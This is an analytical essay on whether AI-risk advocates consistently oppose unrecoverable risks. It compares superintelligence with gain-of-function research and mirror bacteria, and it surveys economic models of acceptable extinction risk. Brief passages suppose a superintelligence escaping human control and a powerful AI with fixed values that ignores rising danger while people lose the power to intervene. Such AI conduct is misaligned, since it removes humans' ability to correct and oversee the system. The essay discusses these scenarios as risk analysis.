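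In other ways, progress in AI strengthens the case for the fund. *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*, on the fund's blog, argues that if discovery speeds up, it becomes more valuable to remove the approvals and permits that delay new technologies. An AI that designed hundreds of promising drugs would do patients little good if each drug waited years for a trial. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Launch* also treats growth and AI safety as compatible. It suggests that AI could begin a golden age of growth and proposes projects to speed up science and strengthen security in time.

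### One worldview or a portfolio of causes?

On 9 July 2026 the foundation put Caleb Watney, a co-founder of IFP, in charge of its US policy work on both economic growth and AI safety. As its first managing director of public policy, he is responsible for US AI policy, the Abundance and Growth Fund and government relations, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). At IFP he managed work on AI, skilled immigration and how governments fund science. He says "good outcomes are correlated" because AI, housing, energy and science policy all depend on wiser and more capable institutions.

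Watney does have a common outlook that covers both causes, but it is an outlook about government, not about a posthuman future.

The views of other senior staff make it less likely that a single worldview explains both programs. Berger, who made the foundation's early YIMBY grants, recalls in his 2026 letter that he at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He took it more seriously after AI kept improving faster than he expected. Clancy doubts that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) would cause explosive economic growth, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the effective altruism movement. It would be odd for the people running the growth work to have such doubts if growth and AI safety were both steps toward a techno-utopia.

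The foundation's other spending also looks more like a portfolio. It set aside $175 million in 2026 for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries. That is more than four times what the Abundance and Growth Fund spends in an average year. Its work on farm animals does not advance human expansion into space.

A critic could answer that the foundation's real priority is AI safety, which will receive far more in 2026 than housing and growth. Berger has also said that Good Ventures is now open to supporting work on digital minds, which concerns whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. This interest fits Torres's account better than zoning reform does, although someone might study the question only to avoid cruelty. Either way, the choice of causes depends partly on what two wealthy donors are willing to fund.

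The foundation's influence also makes it harder to tell how often people arrive at both views independently. It helped start IFP, where Watney worked before he took charge of the foundation's US policy work. Clancy was still a senior fellow at IFP when Open Philanthropy made him the fund's permanent head. Watney and Clancy's agreement is therefore weak evidence that support for growth and concern about AI naturally go together. Even the California senators who voted for both SB 79 and SB 53 had heard from housing campaigners the foundation funded. People who reached both views without the foundation's money or staff would be better evidence.

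## Biotechnology: support for faster trials, limits on dangerous organisms

Many AI risk advocates want drugs, which affect only the people who take them, to be available sooner, but would prefer that nobody ever made organisms that could infect everyone. Their rule about unrecoverable loss would look like an excuse if AI were the only technology they wanted to stop, so biotechnology is a good test of it.

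### Challenge trials and faster medicines

To test a vaccine, researchers usually give it to thousands of people, give thousands more a placebo, and wait for some of them to catch the disease. Pfizer's trial of its Covid vaccine enrolled over 43,000 people and reached its main result after 170 had fallen ill. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect the volunteers, so they don't have to wait and may need only about a hundred people.

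This saves more time when the disease is rare. Few American travelers catch cholera, so an ordinary trial among them would have been far too slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a cholera vaccine for travelers in 2016 largely because of a challenge trial. Volunteers drank cholera bacteria ten days after vaccination, and the vaccine prevented about 90 per cent of moderate and severe cases.

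Challenge trials saved much less time during Covid than their supporters had hoped. The campaign group 1Day Sooner, founded in spring 2020, signed up more than 30,000 people willing to take part. But the virus spread so fast that Pfizer's ordinary trial had its first results in under four months. British researchers didn't infect their first volunteer until March 2021, when millions of people had already been vaccinated. A challenge trial is unlikely to help much in a fast-moving pandemic unless the facilities and ethical approvals are ready early.

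The British study infected about half of its 36 volunteers, who were aged 18 to 29. None became seriously ill, though some had trouble with their sense of smell for months. Nobody could have guaranteed that result in 2020, when doctors had few treatments. Campaigners compared the risk of death with that of donating a kidney, which kills about 3 in 10,000 donors. Volunteers can accept such a risk for themselves but not for the people they live with, so researchers quarantine them until they are no longer infectious.

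Coefficient Giving wants quicker approval of clinical trials and, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, helped fund the challenge-trial advocacy group 1Day Sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares publicly support challenge trials and blame the FDA for delaying good drugs. These positions are consistent with a fear of unrecoverable loss, because patients can refuse a new drug and regulators can withdraw it. A few medicines can spread from person to person. The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine occasionally mutates and infects people who never took it, but health workers can respond by vaccinating more people.

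### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an infectious agent or toxin in ways that make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. They hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In the best-known experiments, from 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people.

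Supporters think such work shows health officials which mutations to watch for. The American Society for Microbiology argues that shutting down broad categories of research would leave the United States less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should instead invest in safer facilities and training.

Critics say the research could start the pandemic it is meant to prevent. Reason reported that Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), made this argument at the White House in May 2025 and denied that the research protects anyone from pandemics. Smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978 and killed a medical photographer, and SARS escaped from one in Beijing in 2004. Health workers contained both outbreaks, but they might fail to contain a virus that scientists had altered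 to spread more easily.

Experts disagree widely about how likely such a failure is. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on a transmissible, virulent flu virus in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic, or between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Fouchier replied that, given the precautions in his own laboratory, a pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the general record of laboratory infections, while Fouchier gave much more weight to his laboratory's specialized equipment and vaccinated staff. This gap suggests that the risk from superintelligence will be even harder to estimate, because virologists at least know what their experiments involve.

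### The American rules in 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It replaces a 2024 policy and earlier guidance from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The ban covers research that is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

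Research that might produce one of these outcomes, but with less certainty, goes to an independent board. The board normally recommends within 90 days whether an agency may fund it. Institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

The rules were not yet fully in operation in autumn 2026. Agencies had 90 days to establish the board and 120 days, until mid-November, to publish detailed guidance. Until both are in place, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps on hold all research that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous.

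The ban also has a large gap because it applies only to federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and that federal policy leaves out most privately funded research. Institutions that take federal grants must now report any dangerous work that others pay for, but the U.S. government says further action would be necessary to stop that work. A funding ban still has a strong effect on virology, which depends heavily on public grants, but it would have almost none on frontier AI, which companies mostly fund themselves.

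Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has criticized this kind of research for years, welcomes the ban. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he says it covers both the bird flu experiments and the resurrection of the 1918 flu virus. But experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that the ban will weaken preparation for outbreaks. Its effects will depend largely on how the board treats borderline cases, since an experiment that changes which hosts a virus can infect might be reckless or routine.

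The policy reflects the government's ordinary judgment that the benefits of some research don't justify the risks. It doesn't follow the rule about unrecoverable loss, because its examples of significant consequences include harms that humanity would survive, such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system and the loss of trade in an important farm product.

In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed broader safety rules that would cover all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research. An agency can evidently support less regulation for most biology and a ban on a small part of it without holding any view about superintelligence.

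### What mirror life is

Many biological molecules have a mirror image, just as a left hand has a right one. An enzyme that works on a molecule often can't work on its mirror image, much as a left hand won't fit a right-handed glove. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars in its DNA and RNA. Mirror life would reverse both. Nobody has made a mirror cell, but chemists have made mirror versions of some large biological molecules.

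The writer Jason Crawford, a technology enthusiast who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, explains the danger in *biological risk from the mirror world*. A mirror virus would probably be harmless, because it couldn't use our cells to copy itself. But bacteria can reproduce without our cells, so a mirror bacterium could enter through a cut, feed on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, and multiply.

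The body might be slow to stop a mirror bacterium. Many of the enzymes that attack bacteria would not fit the mirror versions of their targets. Immune cells also usually have to cut an invader's proteins into pieces and display them to other cells before the body can produce antibodies in large numbers. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting. The bacterium could then multiply unchecked and cause something like sepsis, even if its ordinary version was harmless.

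Outside the body, mirror bacteria would be safe from the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria and probably from many predators. They could also infect animals and plants. Doctors might develop mirror antibiotics, and farmers might protect some crops, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. Jason Crawford thinks that if mirror bacteria overran the world, the best outcome might be that humans survive with the few other species they manage to protect.

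None of this is certain. A commenter on his essay put the chance that a mirror bacterium would be meaningfully more dangerous than the original below 1 per cent. The commenter argued that people can produce antibodies to many unnatural substances, and that ordinary bacteria would probably outcompete a mirror version that struggled to find food. Others replied that antibodies are little use if the immune signal that triggers them fails, and that plants and insects don't have antibodies at all. Some bacteria can also live by photosynthesis, without food from other organisms. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, published by kz24.news, reports that Britain's government science advisers say reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect people.

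### The warning of December 2024

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even in a very secure laboratory, and that funders refuse to support attempts. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field but changed their minds after studying the risks, much as Yudkowsky turned in 2002 against something he had hoped to see built.

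They estimated that the technology was at least a decade away and would need a lot of money. A footnote in the 2026 American policy lists the creation of mirror organisms as an example of prohibited research. Scientists and policy experts met in Singapore that September to discuss possible safeguards. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports progress on ways to detect mirror life.

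The most detailed plan comes from the research organization RAND. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Nidhi Kalra, Forrest Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments have to act before anyone makes the first mirror organism, because containment might become impossible as soon as one exists. They expect few reliable warning signs, so they don't think governments can wait and adjust the rules as they learn. Yudkowsky and Soares say nearly the same about the first superintelligence.

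Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so, and to work openly with China. This is easier to recommend for mirror life than for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria seem to offer little benefit to anyone. Amodei rejects an AI pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, but a government has much less reason to fear falling behind on a bacterium that would infect its own population. A few people might still want to use mirror bacteria as a weapon, or might not believe the warnings about them.

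There is also disagreement about where mirror-life research should stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and they tend not to provoke an immune reaction. The scientists behind the warning would allow them but prohibit making a complete mirror cell or taking steps that lead easily to one, such as building a full mirror genome. Some researchers have proposed a series of points at which scientists would pause to debate whether to continue. A response in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that this procedure suits legitimate researchers but does too little about people who want to cause a catastrophe. The AI ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want also raises the question of where to draw the line, since it has to cover earlier research that doesn't yet endanger anyone.

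### Does one rule fit all four?

| | Challenge trials | Enhanced pathogens | Mirror bacteria | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it harm people who never agreed to it? | Only if quarantine fails | Yes, by infection | Yes, by infection, and through damage to crops and ecosystems | Yes, if it escaped human control |
| Could the harm be global? | Very unlikely | Yes, if the pathogen spread easily | Yes | Yes |
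| Could humanity recover? | Yes, though a volunteer could die | Probably, after many deaths | Perhaps not | No, if it killed everyone |
| How good is the evidence of danger? | Good, from many past trials | Good evidence of leaks, but estimates of pandemic risk vary enormously | Experiments on mirror molecules, but no mirror cell to study | Arguments and the behavior of weaker systems, but no superintelligence to study |
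| What would people lose without it? | Faster vaccines for some diseases | Disputed help in preparing for outbreaks | Very little, if mirror molecules remain legal | Possibly cures for most major diseases and much faster growth |

A rule against unrecoverable loss permits challenge trials and forbids both mirror bacteria and superintelligence, if the warnings about them are credible. Enhanced pathogens are a harder case. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. An engineered pathogen could be worse, but a flu virus that killed tens of millions would not cause an unrecoverable loss. Someone who wants to restrict such a virus under this rule alone would have to show that it could end civilization or kill everyone.

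Advocates can handle this case with two standards. If humanity would survive a mistake, they can weigh the benefits against the harm, as Yudkowsky and Soares did when they approved of coal. Gain-of-function research can fail this standard without threatening extinction, because it could kill far more people than London's coal smoke and its benefits are much less certain. If humanity might not survive a mistake, advocates can demand strong evidence of safety before anyone takes the risk. Together these standards fit all four cases. But the decision on enhanced pathogens then depends only on weighing benefits against harm, so it is weak evidence of whether advocates follow the stricter standard.

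Superintelligence differs from mirror bacteria mainly in how much people would lose by not building it. The expected value formula would allow a risk of extinction of up to 50 per cent for a technology that doubled the value of the future, but only up to about 0.1 per cent for one that made the future 0.1 per cent more valuable. Even the commenter who put the danger from mirror bacteria below 1 per cent could therefore support a ban. Aaronson put the risk from AI at about 2 per cent, but could favor going ahead because he expected so much good from it.

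People can consistently accept the case against mirror life and reject a ban on superintelligence. They might think that AI is less likely than mirror life to cause extinction, that its benefits justify more risk, or that developers can correct mistakes as they go. Advocates need to answer each of these positions, and the comparison with mirror bacteria doesn't do that.

### Was the rule made up to fit AI?

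A critic could reply that two flexible standards will fit almost any set of opinions, and that advocates chose these standards after deciding to oppose AI. Dates can help test this, because AI risk was a fairly obscure subject before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Some people concerned about AI wanted limits on dangerous pathogens years before ChatGPT was released. In 2017 Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that the price of gain-of-function research should include the damage it might do to the public, for instance by requiring laboratories to buy insurance. In 2020 their colleague Toby Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in ten from AI.

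But these people were already worried about AI. Nick Bostrom, who founded the institute, included engineered pathogens and badly programmed superintelligence in a 2002 list of existential risks. The rule is too old to be an excuse invented after 2022, but it may not have come before the fear of AI. Yudkowsky's history is more mixed. His early fear of nanotechnology only made him hurry toward superintelligence, and he doesn't seem to have thought that a danger of extinction was a reason to stop until he saw that danger in his own project.

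Lipsitch made the same distinction as AI risk advocates, accepting risky experiments on volunteers but not ones that might infect everyone else, though his opinions about biology have nothing to do with AI. In 2014 he helped organize scientists who wanted to halt experiments that made dangerous viruses more transmissible, and that October the government paused funding for some of them. In March 2020 he and two colleagues proposed challenge trials on volunteers to speed up Covid vaccines.

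Mirror life is a better test of the advocates, because most of them had no opinion about it before December 2024. They had already said that society should avoid risks from which humanity could not recover, and that rule clearly applied to mirror life. The test is not fully independent, since Inglesby co-wrote the warning and directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. But leading synthetic biologists also co-wrote it, even though their field would have to give up a goal.

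Jason Crawford also writes in his essay that he would reconsider if scientists could work in a robotic laboratory orbiting the Sun, far from Earth, that received supplies and never sent anything back, or if some future technology let people control an outbreak across whole ecosystems. Both conditions concern containing and correcting a mistake, as the targeted exception implies.

However, the advocates give up almost nothing by opposing mirror bacteria, because they never wanted to create them. It would be more impressive if they followed the rule when it meant giving up a technology they hoped for. For Yudkowsky and Soares, that technology might be human intelligence augmentation, if Beren is right about its dangers.

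## Economic growth: how much risk is faster growth worth?

AI risk advocates who support economic growth could sacrifice a great deal of it by opposing superintelligence, whereas they lose almost nothing by opposing mirror bacteria. Amodei expects AI to accelerate growth enormously, and Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund spends about $40 million a year trying to accelerate it by other means. If growth is as valuable as its supporters believe, perhaps they should accept some risk of extinction to get so much more of it. Several economists have tried to estimate how much risk would be worth accepting.

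### What extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value people put on staying alive. He values the life of a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years at about $10 million, or about $250,000 for each year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

How much risk faster growth is worth depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this by the curvature of utility, written γ. If curvature is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar. At a curvature of 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, and at 3, to an eighth. Above 1, the gains shrink so fast that even infinite consumption would improve a year of life by only a limited amount.

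A simplified illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose AI would either multiply everyone's consumption by ten or kill everyone, and that without it consumption would stay where it is. Let today's consumption be 1, and count death as zero. The value of a year of life at consumption *c* is then

*u*(*c*) = 6 + (*c*¹⁻ᵞ − 1) / (1 − γ),

or 6 + ln *c* when γ is 1. If *p* is the risk of extinction, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − *p*) × *u*(10) is greater than *u*(1), which is 6. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

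*p** = 1 − 6 / *u*(10).

| Curvature | Value of a year of life at ten times the consumption | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 8.30 | 28% | Anything short of certain death |
| 2 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

If the utility function has a curvature of 2, ten times the consumption makes life only 15 per cent better, so people should refuse a risk of death above 13 per cent. Logarithmic utility justifies a large risk in Jones's model, even though it rules out any risk of ruin in the Kelly argument, because Jones treats death as the loss of a fairly good life rather than as infinitely bad.

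Poorer people have more to gain. By the same formula, with a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a risk of up to 26 per cent for a tenfold increase in consumption. No single level of risk would suit everyone because, as Jones points out, rich and poor people will feel very differently about using AI but would all face the same risk of extinction.

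### Jones's results

Jones first imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1 per cent chance of ending the world each year that people use it. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". In his model, people should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. That value starts at six years' consumption and rises as people get richer.

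With logarithmic utility and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, the value of life rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years. They would be 55 times as rich if they survived, but would have a one in three chance of dying out. If utility has a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, they should never start using the AI, even with logarithmic utility.

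His second model has a single risk of extinction, which everyone faces when the AI is first used. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The highest risks that Jones finds acceptable are:

| Curvature | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10% and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
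| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At curvatures of 2 and 3, the limits in the first two columns are lower than in the tenfold illustration, mainly because people would eventually get rich without AI. Longer lives raise the limits far more than even infinite wealth does. An extra year of life does not lose its value the way an extra dollar does, so Jones describes gains in life expectancy as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

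### Future generations and better medicine

Counting future generations can make the acceptable risk much smaller. At 2 per cent a year, ordinary growth would multiply consumption by ten in about 116 years. Later generations would gain nothing from an AI that had only made their ancestors rich sooner, but they would never exist if it had killed those ancestors. If there are ten generations of equal size and only the first gains from AI, the highest acceptable risk falls to a tenth of its previous level, from 13 per cent to 1.3 per cent at a curvature of 2. Jones finds that if AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls to zero as people give more and more weight to the future.

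Better medicine raises the acceptable risk. If AI doubled lifespans as well as multiplying consumption by ten, the highest acceptable risk in the illustration would be 57 per cent at a curvature of 2. Jones's own figure is 29 per cent, partly because he discounts the extra years, which come late in life. When he gives more weight to the future, the limit rises above 90 per cent because every later generation also lives longer. That result depends partly on assuming a constant birth rate, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. But even with a fixed number of births, he finds that doubling lifespans could justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

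These results depend on Jones's assumption that, without AI, the death rate would stay at 1 per cent a year forever. If ordinary medicine would have doubled lifespans one generation later, AI would again benefit only the first generation, and with ten generations the 57 per cent limit would fall to 5.7 per cent. Someone who cares about the distant future therefore needs to know whether AI would find cures that people would otherwise never find, or only find them sooner.

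Jones also treats a one in ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. AI risk advocates who think AI deserves special treatment because extinction is unrecoverable will reject that, and Jones says that rejecting it could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

The other omission is the option of waiting until AI is safer. Suppose someone has 40 years to live, curvature is 2, and the tenfold AI carries a 10 per cent risk today. Using it now is better than never using it, but waiting ten years is better still if the risk falls below 9 per cent. Each year of waiting only means living at the present standard instead of a richer one. This leaves out people who would die during the wait but whom AI might have cured. For someone already old or ill, the chance of a cure could outweigh everything else.

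Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* considers AI pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. In the corrected version, some pause is best in certain cases. Jones also examines safety spending in a 2025 paper, which he lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

### The danger of standing still

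Jones's comparison also assumes that a world without AI faces no risk of extinction. William MacAskill disputes that kind of assumption in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if she stays where she is. In his view, a civilization that stopped advancing now would keep its nuclear weapons and its ability to engineer pathogens without developing better protection against them. He also worries that progress could slow without anyone choosing it, because new ideas are getting harder to find and falling birth rates will eventually leave fewer people to look for them.

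Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, made a similar case in *The Risks of Stagnation*, writing that "it is stagnation that is risky". He and the economist Philip Trammell model the argument mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They first assume that each level of technology carries some annual chance of catastrophe. If technology stopped at a level where that chance was 0.1 per cent, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five thousand. Faster progress reduces the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. But it can save humanity only if technology eventually becomes very safe, and the model at this stage doesn't explain why that would happen.

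Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Aschenbrenner writes, in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), that faster growth makes this change happen sooner. Risk rises at first, while society is poor and accepts dangerous technologies, and then falls as safety spending catches up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

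In their model, a society with technology level *A* consumes a share *x* of what it could produce and gives up the rest for safety. The annual risk of catastrophe is proportional to

*A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ.

Here α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how well sacrificing consumption reduces the danger. In their main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share as before, the risk doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level and put all the extra output into safety, *x* halves and the risk falls to half its original level.

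Long-term survival depends on three conditions in this model:

- Curvature must be above 1, or people will keep wanting more consumption too much to spend enough on safety.
- β must be greater than α, so that safety spending can outpace the danger.
- Governments must respond reasonably well, by restricting dangerous technologies or paying for protection when it is worth the cost.

The condition on curvature makes it hard to use both models to defend rapid AI development. Jones's one in three risk and 35 per cent limit depend on utility being logarithmic or nearly so. But with logarithmic utility, catastrophe is certain in the long run in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, even with the best policy. If curvature is high enough for growth to improve safety, accepting the risk in Jones's model is much less attractive unless AI also lengthens lives.

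Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object to the condition on safety spending. They believe researchers can't yet tell a real solution to alignment from a false one. If they're right, a richer society could spend far more on AI safety without becoming much safer. Aschenbrenner accepted a version of this point when he first proposed the model. He wrote that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the risk rises steeply as the economy grows and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

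### What the model implies for an AI pause

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example sets the present risk of catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent a year and gives humanity a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping all technology for ten years at the present level of risk would lower it by about the same amount. By these numbers, even a complete halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by much more than one percentage point. A pause on frontier AI alone should lower the chance of survival by less than a complete halt would.

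Waiting is riskier if the present danger from other sources is greater. Alexander's guesses for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and social decline add up to roughly 0.5 per cent a year, so a ten-year pause would have to reduce the risk from AI by four or five percentage points to offset that risk. That is still quite feasible if the risk from AI is 20 per cent and researchers use the time well, but impossible if it is 2 per cent.

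The case for speed is also weaker when the danger comes from developing a new technology rather than from living with an existing one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this danger transition risk. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, going faster doesn't change the total risk, but stopping before those experiments avoids it. If hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, faster growth can increase the total. Extra spending on safety may offset this, especially if one precaution protects against several experiments, as monitoring sewage for new pathogens does. But if all the risk comes from transitions, stopping completely is always safest.

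Building the first superintelligence looks like a transition risk, and companies in a race have less time to test their models. But AI might help protect people from existing dangers such as engineered pandemics, and a pause would delay that help. In the new abstract of their paper, revised in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That is a good argument against stopping growth altogether, but it doesn't show how fast a government should develop one especially dangerous technology.

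Some readers have drawn a broader lesson. The 2PM business blog post *Strategy* (2026) concludes from the revised paper that risk is "outrun" and not eliminated by waiting, and compares civilization with consumer brands that survive disruption by moving faster. The newsletter article *AI acceleration*, subtitled "the solution to AI risk", also draws on the revised paper. But in the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes their imagined society safer. They write that if Andreessen thinks society should never give up much consumption for safety, he can't get that conclusion from their paper.

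They also warn that their result assumes progress speeds up in all technologies, and that speeding up dangerous technologies but not protective ones could make survival impossible. They recommend measures against existential risk that are "sufficiently targeted" and do little harm to general progress, which is close to what AI risk advocates say they want.

### Will richer societies really choose safety?

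The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger, according to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that the 2020 version made risk depend on consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version makes risk depend on technology, which they believe answers his objection. The change does answer his objection to the equations, but it leaves open whether real governments would behave like the one in the model.

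In a 2019 discussion of an early draft called *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter named Carl argued that a country may develop dangerous technology because it fears that a rival will conquer it, and that getting richer doesn't remove this fear. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states getting ahead is an example. Two rich countries might both prefer a safer world and still race. They would need an agreement like the one MIRI proposes, and extra wealth would help only if it made them more willing to sign.

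Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner raise a problem specific to AI in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect people to notice the growing danger and then spend more on safety. But if a powerful AI is making the decisions, and its values become fixed before anyone realizes that growth is increasing the danger, it might underestimate the risk and do nothing about it. By then people may also have lost the power to intervene, even if they are rich enough to pay for more safety.

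In another reply, in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter accepts that rushing through a dangerous period can help but doubts that it works if the peak danger from AI is high enough. The commenter would prefer to lower the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth. Many AI risk advocates would be satisfied with that if they thought it would work in time.

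### Ordinary science and biological risk

Matt Clancy, who now runs the Abundance and Growth Fund, examined a more ordinary kind of progress in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). He asks what would happen if science stopped for a year. People would later be slightly poorer and die slightly younger than they would have otherwise, but technologies for making new pandemics might also arrive a year later. His preferred model, which already allows for deadlier pandemics, is the source of Coefficient Giving's estimate that science is 70 times as valuable as cash for someone earning $50,000.

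Clancy calculates that science remains worthwhile as long as those pandemics kill less than about 0.13 to 0.15 per cent of people a year. The top of that range is roughly equivalent to losing half of humanity every 320 years. From a forecasting tournament, he derives estimates of about 0.002 per cent a year for superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting short-term events, and about 0.04 per cent for biosecurity experts. Even the experts' figure would reduce the benefits of science by only about a third.

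Including the risk of extinction changes the calculation. The experts' answers imply a risk of about 0.023 per cent a year, more than 140 times the superforecasters' figure. With the experts' figure, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of present welfare. The threshold rises to 20,000 to 100,000 years with the superforecasters' figure.

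Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. The people in the tournament who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower odds of extinction. Those who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds to disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. Even if the experts are right, he thinks there is an even chance that the discoveries needed to cause extinction already exist, and, if they don't, an even chance that faster science would reduce the danger. That leaves about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He admits that his estimates aren't really this precise, and that a small chance of losing an enormously valuable future could still outweigh the benefits.

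His estimate doesn't cover the danger from AI itself. He leaves it out partly because companies carry out most AI research, while universities still make most of the basic discoveries in biology. So someone can accept his case for funding science and still oppose faster AI development. AI still affects his argument, because it could make biological weapons easier to build and could also help people defend against them. If it does both, it would be better for the defenses to arrive before the weapons.

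Clancy worked for Open Philanthropy when he wrote his report, and the foundation also supported Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. A funder that wants both growth and safety has an obvious interest in learning that they are compatible. But all three authors describe conditions under which faster progress would be harmful, and readers can check their calculations.

### Values and probabilities

Some of these disagreements are about values, and evidence can't settle them. They include how much future generations should count and whether extinction is worse than the deaths it would involve. Curvature is partly a factual matter, because economists can estimate it from people's behavior. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a central estimate of 1.5, which would make the highest acceptable risk in the tenfold illustration 19 per cent. But how people treat their own money doesn't determine how a government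 should weigh everyone's wealth against their survival.

Other disagreements are about what would happen, including how likely AI is to kill everyone, whether it would make people ten times richer, how soon medicine would find the same cures without AI, and whether researchers could make AI safer during a pause. Better evidence could in principle resolve these, although some of it might arrive too late.

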